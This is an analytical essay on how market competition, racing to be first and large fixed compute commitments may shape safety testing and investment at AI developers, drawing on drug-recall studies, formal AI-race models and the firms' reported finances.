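Competition can also make such large increases possible, because more customers buy from competitors and could switch. But they will switch only if they can see that the product is safer. If they can't, the company gains only what it saves in repairs and claims, and a competitor that skips the spending can charge a dollar less.

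Heavy capital spending can make price wars worse. The owner of an idle plant would rather sell at any price above running costs than not sell at all. When an industry has built too much capacity, competition can therefore push margins close to zero, which leaves firms little reason to spend on quality to attract customers.

### Recalls of generic drugs

Generic drugs are a good example of a product whose buyers can see the price but not the quality. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a US manufacturer sell a copy of an existing drug after showing that it is equivalent to the original, without running its own clinical trials. The manufacturer can't change the drug but has a lot of freedom in how to make it. For instance, federal rules require it to train its employees but leave the method and thoroughness to managers. A pharmacy can easily compare the prices of two copies, but it can't see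 how well each factory maintains its machines.

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) found that more competition went with more recalls for manufacturing problems. The study measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs and compared it with 12 years of recall data, which included 939 recalls at 64 firms (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*). Shah told Medical Xpress (2018) that firms under pressure may hire less experienced workers, service their equipment less often or buy cheaper ingredients.

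Recalls increased only for serious defects, meaning those that can kill people or cause reversible harm. Recalls for minor problems, such as labeling mistakes, became less common. Managers have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug but a lot of choice about recalling one with a misprinted label. According to Roddel, the researchers therefore suspect that firms under competitive pressure overlook minor problems.

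If they are right, the total number of recalls could hide most of the damage. Suppose a firm's products have 10 serious defects and 40 minor ones, and it recalls all of the serious ones and half of the minor ones, for 30 recalls in total. Competition then increases both kinds of defect by 50%, and the firm starts to recall only a quarter of the minor ones. It now recalls 15 of each kind, which is still 30 in total, but the defects left on the market have risen from 20 to 45.

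The study shows a correlation, and drugs that attract many manufacturers may differ from others in ways that affect recalls. They may sell in larger volumes, so more people notice faults. But higher sales should also have led to more minor recalls, and those fell. The rise in serious recalls combined with the fall in minor ones is therefore stronger evidence that competition affects recalls than the rise alone. We still don't know how many minor problems firms overlooked, because nobody counted the defects that firms didn't recall.

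The number of competitors may matter less than whether they compete on price. Ball and colleagues cite research showing that competition improves quality when a regulator sets the price. With the price fixed, quality is one of the few ways left to attract customers. When firms set their own prices, some studies find that competition lowers quality and others that it raises it.

### Racing to be first

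Releasing first is most valuable when early customers stay. In the earlier example about when to release, suppose each week of delay also lost the firm customers worth $7,000 to a rival. The weekly cost of delay would rise from $8,000 to $15,000, and the firm would test for two weeks instead of three. The rival would face the same choice, so if either firm shortened its testing, the other would have a reason to do the same.

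In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified AI race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they went on to win or tie. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

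Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those with a maximum of 60%, although the researchers had predicted that players facing the higher maximum would choose it less often. The results also didn't support their prediction that players' general attitudes to risk would affect these choices.

The researchers then ran an analysis of 338 players that they had not planned. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if their rival had just done so. Falling behind seemed to matter too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it applied only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

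Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how much more safely people would have acted without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI developer that takes risks can also endanger its rivals and the public.

### How much a race could shorten AI development

Formal models of AI races go back to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, points out that these developers choose only once, so they can't watch a rival and respond. Researchers have since built models to measure how strong the pressure to sacrifice safety is or to find out when it stops.

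*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

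A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. Taking an extra month gives safety research more time to make every later stage less dangerous, but it also exposes the world to existing models for another month. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard the "value of a month", V. Hazard here means the monthly rate of catastrophe, summed over the whole period. A rate of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

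If only one of N labs delays by a month, the total hazard falls by only V/N. The lab also receives its profits a month later, which costs it r, the monthly return that investors require. And it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market. It therefore accepts the delay only if

V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps. Multiplying both sides by N gives V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π. If a rule made all the labs delay together, the hazard would fall by the full V and no lab would lose ground to another. The labs would then accept the delay if V > r.

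Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at 50% and κ at 0.075, which means a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for being first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
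| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Only the 69-month figure comes from the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. So the model can't be used to predict how fast real labs would race, but it estimates how much they would slow down under a common rule if those assumptions were right.

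The choice of κ also affects how much of the risk we attribute to the race to be first. Racing labs needed a threshold of 8.3%, and everything else in the model accounted for only 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the rest. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. But if we first make each lab count all of the hazard its own research adds, removing the contest closes only the last 39% of the gap. The average of these two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest and the hazard that labs leave out both matter because each multiplies the effect of the other.

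For some inputs, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. This happens if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because the same danger is then concentrated in fewer months and speeding through them avoids more of it. It also happens if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, since labs would then spend more than half on capability research even without a prize for being first. The labs still race in these cases, often faster than Gan assumed. But if safety research did not reduce later dangers, delay would only add exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

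The 11.8% limit could matter in practice. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, and argues that the probability in the model should be higher than general estimates because it assumes development at full speed.

### What the race model implies for capital recovery

In Gan's model, the need to earn back capital appears only in r, the return that investors require, which is 3% a year. If investors required 10% a year and nothing else changed, a racing lab's threshold would rise from 8.3% to 10%. The model's labs already put three-quarters of their computing power into capability research at a threshold of 8.9%, so they would put in even more at 10%. Under the common rule, the threshold would rise to 0.83%, which would shorten takeoff from 69 months to a little under 55. Impatient investors would therefore speed up development even if the labs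 coordinated perfectly, but most of the pressure on racing labs would still come from competition.

The model leaves out debt and the revenue labs earn from customers. In the model, a lab that slows its research shifts chips to serving customers but gains nothing from doing so. In reality, that revenue would make slowing down less costly, so leaving it out probably makes the model overstate the pressure to race.

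In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81%. These figures assume that adding labs leaves the total hazard unchanged if they all do the same amount of research. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

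One cautious lab lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs slows to the rule's pace, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when all three labs follow it. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk to about 54%, but racing labs respond by increasing capability research to 75%, which offsets some of the benefit.

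If all labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace the common rule sets. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

### When companies stop racing

Companies that share a danger may also restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their pace of development at any time and respond to each other. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

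For a simple example, suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, while equally fast progress by its rival lowers them by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%. The outcome depends on the yearly risk:

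- Below 5%, both firms earn more by racing, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable. Firms may race only because each expects the other to.
- Above 10%, racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Doubling the growth rates in this example doubles both thresholds. The more profitable progress is, the more danger it takes to stop a race.

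In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects that if it races, its rival will too. That threat is weaker if firms can hide what they are developing. A firm that races in secret for a year while safety advances at half speed builds a lead worth six months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this range a safe pace is stable only if firms reveal their progress quickly enough, while above the upper threshold it is stable however long they hide their progress.

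Even when risk is high, firms may not slow down if safety research has already fallen far behind. Waiting for it to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time, while the existing technology stayed dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and firms facing high risk want to stop only if their rivals do. If they can't observe each other well, each may keep going in the hope that the other stops first.

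Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that increasing the harm from a catastrophe doesn't slow the race. In Tan's model, the winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally no matter who causes it. A player who waits still suffers if the rival's technology causes a catastrophe, and gets almost nothing if that technology works. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision about when to release.

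The two models differ on whether a firm makes itself safer by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it does, because a leader that slows down keeps technology closer to what safety research can handle, and its rival may slow down too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead regardless. This seems too strong for competition between companies, since several AI developers can make money at the same time. It may be more realistic if leaders believe that the first to reach a certain capability will dominate everyone else.

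### When business customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a different kind of competition, between businesses that buy access to an AI model. Suppose several travel agencies use the same developer's model to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents less likely.

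An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. This gives it a reason to spend more on safety than would maximize the agencies' joint profit, since customers who switch agencies add nothing to the total. The table uses illustrative numbers in Tsoy's formulas to show the size of the effect. It assumes that the agencies' services are moderately similar, that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the developer does little safety training itself. A value of 100 represents the safety level that two competing agencies choose.

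| Number of agencies | Safety level each chooses | Level that would maximize joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |

In the model, competing agencies choose more safety than a cartel would, but each agency chooses less safety when there are five than when there are two. With more competitors, each agency serves fewer customers, so it saves less by preventing accidents.

The developer can charge higher fees for a safer model. But it has to bargain over those fees, so it gets only part of the benefit and may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. It has more reason to invest when it serves more businesses, because one round of training protects them all. If it serves enough businesses, its investment can outweigh the decline in their own safety investment.

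The finding that competition encourages safety applies to competition between AI companies' customers, not between the AI companies themselves. Tsoy also considers a market with several developers, where businesses can threaten to switch. This lowers the fees they pay but doesn't change the level of safety.

### Who gets hurt

| Model | Who competes | Who pays for an accident | What speed brings | Result |
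|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | AI labs | All labs | Better odds of a prize | Labs develop much faster than they would choose to together |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two AI firms | Both firms | Higher profits and a lead | They race at low risk and can slow down at high risk |
| Tan | Two AI developers | Both developers | Almost the whole prize | They race however large the catastrophe |
| Tsoy | Businesses that use AI | The business that had the accident | No advantage | Businesses invest more than would maximize joint profit |

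In Tsoy's model, an accident hurts the business that had it but not its rivals, so being safer is a competitive advantage. In the race models, a catastrophe hurts every developer equally, including the careful ones, so a developer can gain an advantage over a reckless rival through speed but not through caution. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and any benefit from being first, so its results don't contradict the race models.

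These firms ignore harm to the public unless it affects their own profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms facing a 4% yearly risk of disaster would keep racing even if the disaster would also kill millions of people.

The release example can combine both effects. Suppose the people harmed are the firm's own customers, they can tell which products are safer, and preventing harm wins the firm business from rivals worth another 30% of the harm avoided. Each week of testing would then be worth 70% of the harm it prevents, instead of the 40% the firm would pay for anyway.

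| Delay cost per week | Weeks of testing if harm falls on outsiders | Weeks of testing if harm falls on customers |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000, little rivalry to be first | 3 | 4 |
| $15,000, strong rivalry to be first | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a firm would test its product for three weeks without competition. Competing for safety-conscious customers adds a week of testing, and racing to be first removes a week, so a firm that faces both pressures still tests for three weeks. If the harm falls on people other than the firm's customers, only the race affects testing, and the firm tests for two weeks.

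Competition probably raises some kinds of AI safety and lowers others. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. We should therefore expect competition to improve the kinds of safety that paying customers notice, but to do less for the kinds that protect everyone else, or even weaken them. A study that combined both kinds into a single safety score could find no effect of competition even if it greatly improved one and greatly weakened the other.

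## How much frontier AI developers have to earn back

A race to be first makes delay expensive, and AI developers also have chips and data centers to pay for. How much this adds to the pressure depends on who has promised to pay, and whether they can stop paying if customers leave. Most of the companies involved are in one of three positions:

- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft buy chips with profits from other businesses, such as advertising, shopping and office software.
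- Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power. Many of their contracts are take-or-pay commitments, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it.
- Data-center firms borrow money to build, then repay it from the rent.

Elon Musk's xAI is a mixture, because it belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and rents some of its chips to a competitor.

### Companies that fund chips from other businesses

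Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). By late October, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

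Capital spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction boom, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). So these companies no longer cover all their spending out of profits, but they could buy fewer new chips and still have large, profitable businesses.

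Google and Meta also use many of their chips for other work. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to outside customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. If either company releases an AI model a month late, few of its chips need to sit idle.

### Anthropic's commitments

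Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public in November. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's capital expenditure leaves out nearly all of what it has to earn back, because the company owns little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but at the end of June it was also committed to roughly $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

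A filing in early November put its purchase and lease obligations at $895.4 billion, and an amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing. The amendment also shows when the payments fall:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
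| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, slightly less than it has promised to pay in the first 12 months. Its revenue would have to grow by about 70% to match the average annual payment over the following three years.

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less, about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what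 it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

Some of these commitments are more binding than others. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the October filing, about 70% of which, by value, Anthropic cannot cancel. Its deal with SpaceX is among the more flexible. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment website inter.capital.

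### What is known about OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's finances are harder to check. It sent US regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so most of the recent figures come from journalists' sources. Radar Digital, citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5 billion, nearly 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027.

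OpenAI's revenue has also stopped growing, at least for now. At the end of November, its annualized revenue, a projection of yearly sales from recent use, was about $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). In September it wanted to raise $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The full $20 billion would cover only half of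 the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027, and it may also borrow.

The best-known figure for OpenAI's commitments, $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, appears in Axios' *What's keeping Altman up at night* (2025). The figure is a year old, and without a public filing we can't tell how much of the commitments is binding. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That alone is more than the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for the year, according to Radar Digital.

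xAI can draw on its parent company's money. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion when it listed its shares in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) points out that people who buy SpaceX shares are mainly buying a space company with an AI business attached. This makes it hard to say what xAI itself has to earn back. It also means that xAI could lose money for a long time without its investors leaving.

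### Why a take-or-pay commitment can act like debt

Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $15 billion and spends $10 billion on computing and $3 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $2 billion. Then a fifth of its customers leave, and revenue falls to $12 billion.

| | Pays only for what it uses | Take-or-pay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Computing | $8 billion | $10 billion |
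| Everything else | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Profit or loss | $1 billion profit | $1 billion loss |

If the developer had borrowed to buy the chips and owed its lenders $10 billion a year, it would have lost the same $1 billion. Either way, it owes a fixed amount on a fixed date, whether or not its customers stay. The evidence on debt should therefore apply even to a developer that has never borrowed. Maksimovic and Titman argue that a firm that can't otherwise make a payment may cut quality to raise the cash in time.

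Some of Anthropic's commitments are closer to ordinary borrowing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes used to pay the rent on chips from Broadcom. Interest accumulates at 9% a year instead of coming due in cash. Deferring the interest eases the pressure now but increases it later, because a debt that compounds at this rate grows by about half in five years.

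A take-or-pay contract can still be easier on the buyer than a loan if the supplier has a reason to wait for its money. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A supplier that pushed a customer it partly owns into bankruptcy would lose on both the investment and the contract, so it might well accept a late payment. It could also rent the capacity to someone else, at least while chips are scarce.

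But investors who are also suppliers can create pressure too. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Such a target, like a promised launch date, puts the most pressure on a company that is just short of meeting it.

### Data-center firms that borrow

Amazon could let Anthropic pay late, but a smaller landlord may not be able to. Global Data Center Hub compares the usual arrangement to a store chain signing a 20-year lease on an unbuilt mall. The mall's developer uses the lease to get a construction loan from a bank. The loan is on the developer's books, but the bank is relying on the store chain to keep paying rent.

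If an AI developer asked a data-center firm with a bank loan for more time to pay its rent, the firm would still have to pay its bank. The firm's debt can therefore make the developer's commitments harder to postpone, even if the developer itself owes the bank nothing.

The contracts also vary widely in length. Anthropic's Broadcom chip leases run for five years, but some of its agreements for power and data centers run for 20. A landlord can rent an ordinary data center to someone else, but a gas plant built for one group of data centers is harder to reuse. Its lenders are betting that the data centers' tenant will still be paying after several generations of chips have been replaced.

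These firms don't decide when to release AI models. If they cut corners to save time, they would more likely do so in construction or in how they run their power supply.

### How fast AI chips lose value

Epoch AI estimates that new chips have historically offered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If buyers care only about computing power, an old chip would have to lose 23% of its value each year to compete (1 − 1/1.3), which would leave it worth 27% of its original price after five years. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, so they may lose value faster.

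In 2026, however, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% because demand grew faster than supply. A chip bought in 2025 could therefore earn more in its second year than in its first. Epoch AI gives the example of the SpaceX deal, in which Anthropic is renting all of Colossus 1, an existing xAI data center, and part of a newer one for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, though it may be paying well above the usual price.

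These rents could fall just as quickly if the shortage ended, while payments under long contracts would stay the same. The long-run trend of about 20% to 25% a year is therefore reasonable for planning, but unreliable for predicting any particular year.

### What a week of delay costs

Suppose a developer owns chips worth $50 billion that lose 20% of their value in a year, and its investors require a 10% return. The chips have to earn $10 billion to cover the lost value and $5 billion for the investors. That is $15 billion a year, or about $288 million a week, before paying for electricity and staff. If the chips lost a third of their value in a year, they would have to earn about $417 million a week.

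Each week of safety testing would cost this developer $288 million only if every chip stood idle until the new model came out.

A delayed release would not affect most of the developer's chips. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which less than a third went to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If our developer uses 30% of its fleet to serve customers, a delay affects chips that cost it about $87 million a week, while research continues on the others.

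If those chips keep serving an older model, the developer loses only the extra profit the new one would have made. Suppose that is $20 million a week, or about 7% of what the fleet has to earn.

A delay costs the developer more if a rival wins customers in the meantime. Suppose those customers would have brought in $1 million of profit a week. If they return after 12 weeks, when the developer releases its next model, the developer loses another $12 million. If they stay away for three years, the additional loss is $156 million, ignoring interest.

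| What happens if the release is a week late | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| All the chips stand idle | $288 million |
| Only the chips that serve customers stand idle | $87 million |
| Those chips serve an older model | $20 million |
| They serve an older model, and some customers leave for 12 weeks | $32 million |
| They serve an older model, and some customers leave for three years | $176 million |

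The profit figures are invented, but the comparison shows the result depends much less on the chips' price than on how long customers stay away. The race to be first can matter more than the chips, even at a company that has spent $50 billion on them.

AI customers seem to switch easily. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of spending on API access, which lets other companies build AI models into their software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. A developer can easily lose customers who switch this readily, but it can also win them back more easily with a better model. Releasing a new model a few weeks earlier gains the developer little if customers don't like it.

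A shortage of computing power also reduces one cost of delay. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Global Data Center Hub, so if some customers leave, others can take their place. But the shortage makes tests more expensive, much as high metal prices made an hour of safety training more expensive for mines. If tests used 1% of the fleet, they would cost about $2.9 million a week, or $3.7 million if rents rose by 30%. Both figures are small compared with the other costs.

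A delay costs more if the developer's own researchers also have to wait for the new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that improves AI. Suppose the new model would make research 10% more productive. The 70% of the fleet that does research costs about $202 million a week, so keeping the model from researchers for a week would add about $20 million to the cost of the delay. A company therefore has more reason to resist tests that delay its own use of a model than tests that delay only the public release.

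### Which pressures each type of company faces

| | Idle chips | Fixed payments | Investor expectations | Race for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with other businesses (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft) | Weak | Weak but growing | Moderate | Strong for those with leading models |
| Developers with take-or-pay commitments (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Weak while demand exceeds capacity | Strong, especially for OpenAI | Strong | Strong |
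| Data-center firms that borrow | Strong | Strong | Varies | Affects tenants, not models |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Weak, since it can rent chips out | Hard to separate from SpaceX's | Moderate | Strong |

These ratings are judgments based on the companies' finances and don't measure how the companies behave. All the developers can also fix hosted models cheaply after release, which gives them a reason to release early regardless of their finances.

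The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI seems important because Kini and colleagues found that firms had more recalls if a lot of their debt came due during a crisis, when it was hard to replace. Anthropic has large payments ahead but has found investors easily. OpenAI is using up cash while investors hesitate, so it is closer to the position of those firms. But it is not in financial distress as long as it can raise billions of dollars at a valuation above $1 trillion.

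If a glut of chips made idle capacity cheap, developers with take-or-pay contracts would still owe the same amounts, and they might have fewer customers whose revenue could cover the payments. Fixed payments are therefore most dangerous after a boom, even though idle chips matter least then.

### Cash, valuations and founders' control

Anthropic has raised a large amount of money from shareholders, which it doesn't have to repay, and this could help protect safety from these pressures. Tully reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the November listing raised about $81 billion, according to Landymore. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about another $289 billion by the end of 2030. The total would be roughly $492 billion, against $452 billion of commitments over the same period.

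The remaining $40 billion probably wouldn't quite cover salaries and other costs, which ran at about $12 billion a year in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic could evidently go for years without growing before it ran out of money, so it is hard to argue that it must rush any particular model to pay its bills. A fall in revenue would use up the money faster, and the shareholders who provided it presumably expect the company to do much more than survive.

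High valuations also give companies a lot to lose. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. Nearly all of that value depends on profits the company has yet to make, and Klein and Leffler expected the prospect of such profits to keep firms honest.

Suppose the developer with the $50 billion fleet is worth $500 billion, and further testing would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out half of that value. The testing would be worth $250 million to shareholders. That would justify 12 weeks of delay if each week cost $20 million, but only one week if it cost $176 million. A high valuation therefore gives shareholders a reason to be cautious, but competition for customers can offset most of it.

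Shareholders have little power to push Anthropic's managers to hurry. The seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

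This should weaken one way investor expectations can affect safety, because shareholders can't easily replace a chief executive who misses a forecast. But Anthropic may need to sell more shares to pay for computing, and a lower share price would then cost it money regardless of who holds the votes. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Founders who can ignore impatient shareholders are equally free to delay a release or hurry one.

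## How AI developers have tested and released models under pressure

We can infer some of the pressures on AI developers from their finances, but not how they respond. Since early 2025, OpenAI has reportedly shortened its safety tests, and Anthropic has dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI has also paused some of its training and withheld a model it had planned to release. Nobody knows what either company would have done with less money to earn back, so we have to ask how well pressure to recover capital, rivalry or something else explains each decision.

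### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of months to look for dangers in new models (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, also reported that the tests had become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

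Four days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing its models' most dangerous abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company had therefore built automated tests that could keep up with "this faster cadence", and experts would still do deeper investigations.

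Shorter tests can be just as good if they find flaws faster. Suppose human testers find 10% of a model's remaining flaws each week. They would find 94% of the flaws in 26 weeks, but only 10% in one week. If automated tests found 90% in a week, cutting testing from six months to a week would do little harm. But automated tests mostly look for problems someone has already thought of, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times evidently didn't think automation had made up for the lost time.

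Developers can test models more thoroughly by testing them less often. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six for a model that it kept improving. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of more comprehensive ones.

The OpenAI report is still the clearest sign of corner-cutting in this evidence, because it describes the same company testing for less time than before. City AM attributed the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had larger computing bills and more investors to satisfy in 2025 than in 2023. These pressures all grew together, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the two years.

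### OpenAI's clause about reckless rivals

In the same revision, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

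Even a company that cared only about the public might reasonably spend less on safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model without any. Suppose 100 criminals want to use an AI model for an attack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 used the rival's model instead, OpenAI's safeguards would prevent only 10 attacks.

But other companies can reason the same way. If several developers had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards, and each could say that its own decision made little difference. The requirement to stay more protective than the reckless company doesn't prevent this, because that company may have set a very low standard.

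Rivalry clearly explains this clause, which would be pointless without other developers. Financial pressure could still affect how OpenAI uses it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, which also has to raise money and meet revenue targets, makes the final decision. The clause permits adjustments but does not require them. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to find out about it.

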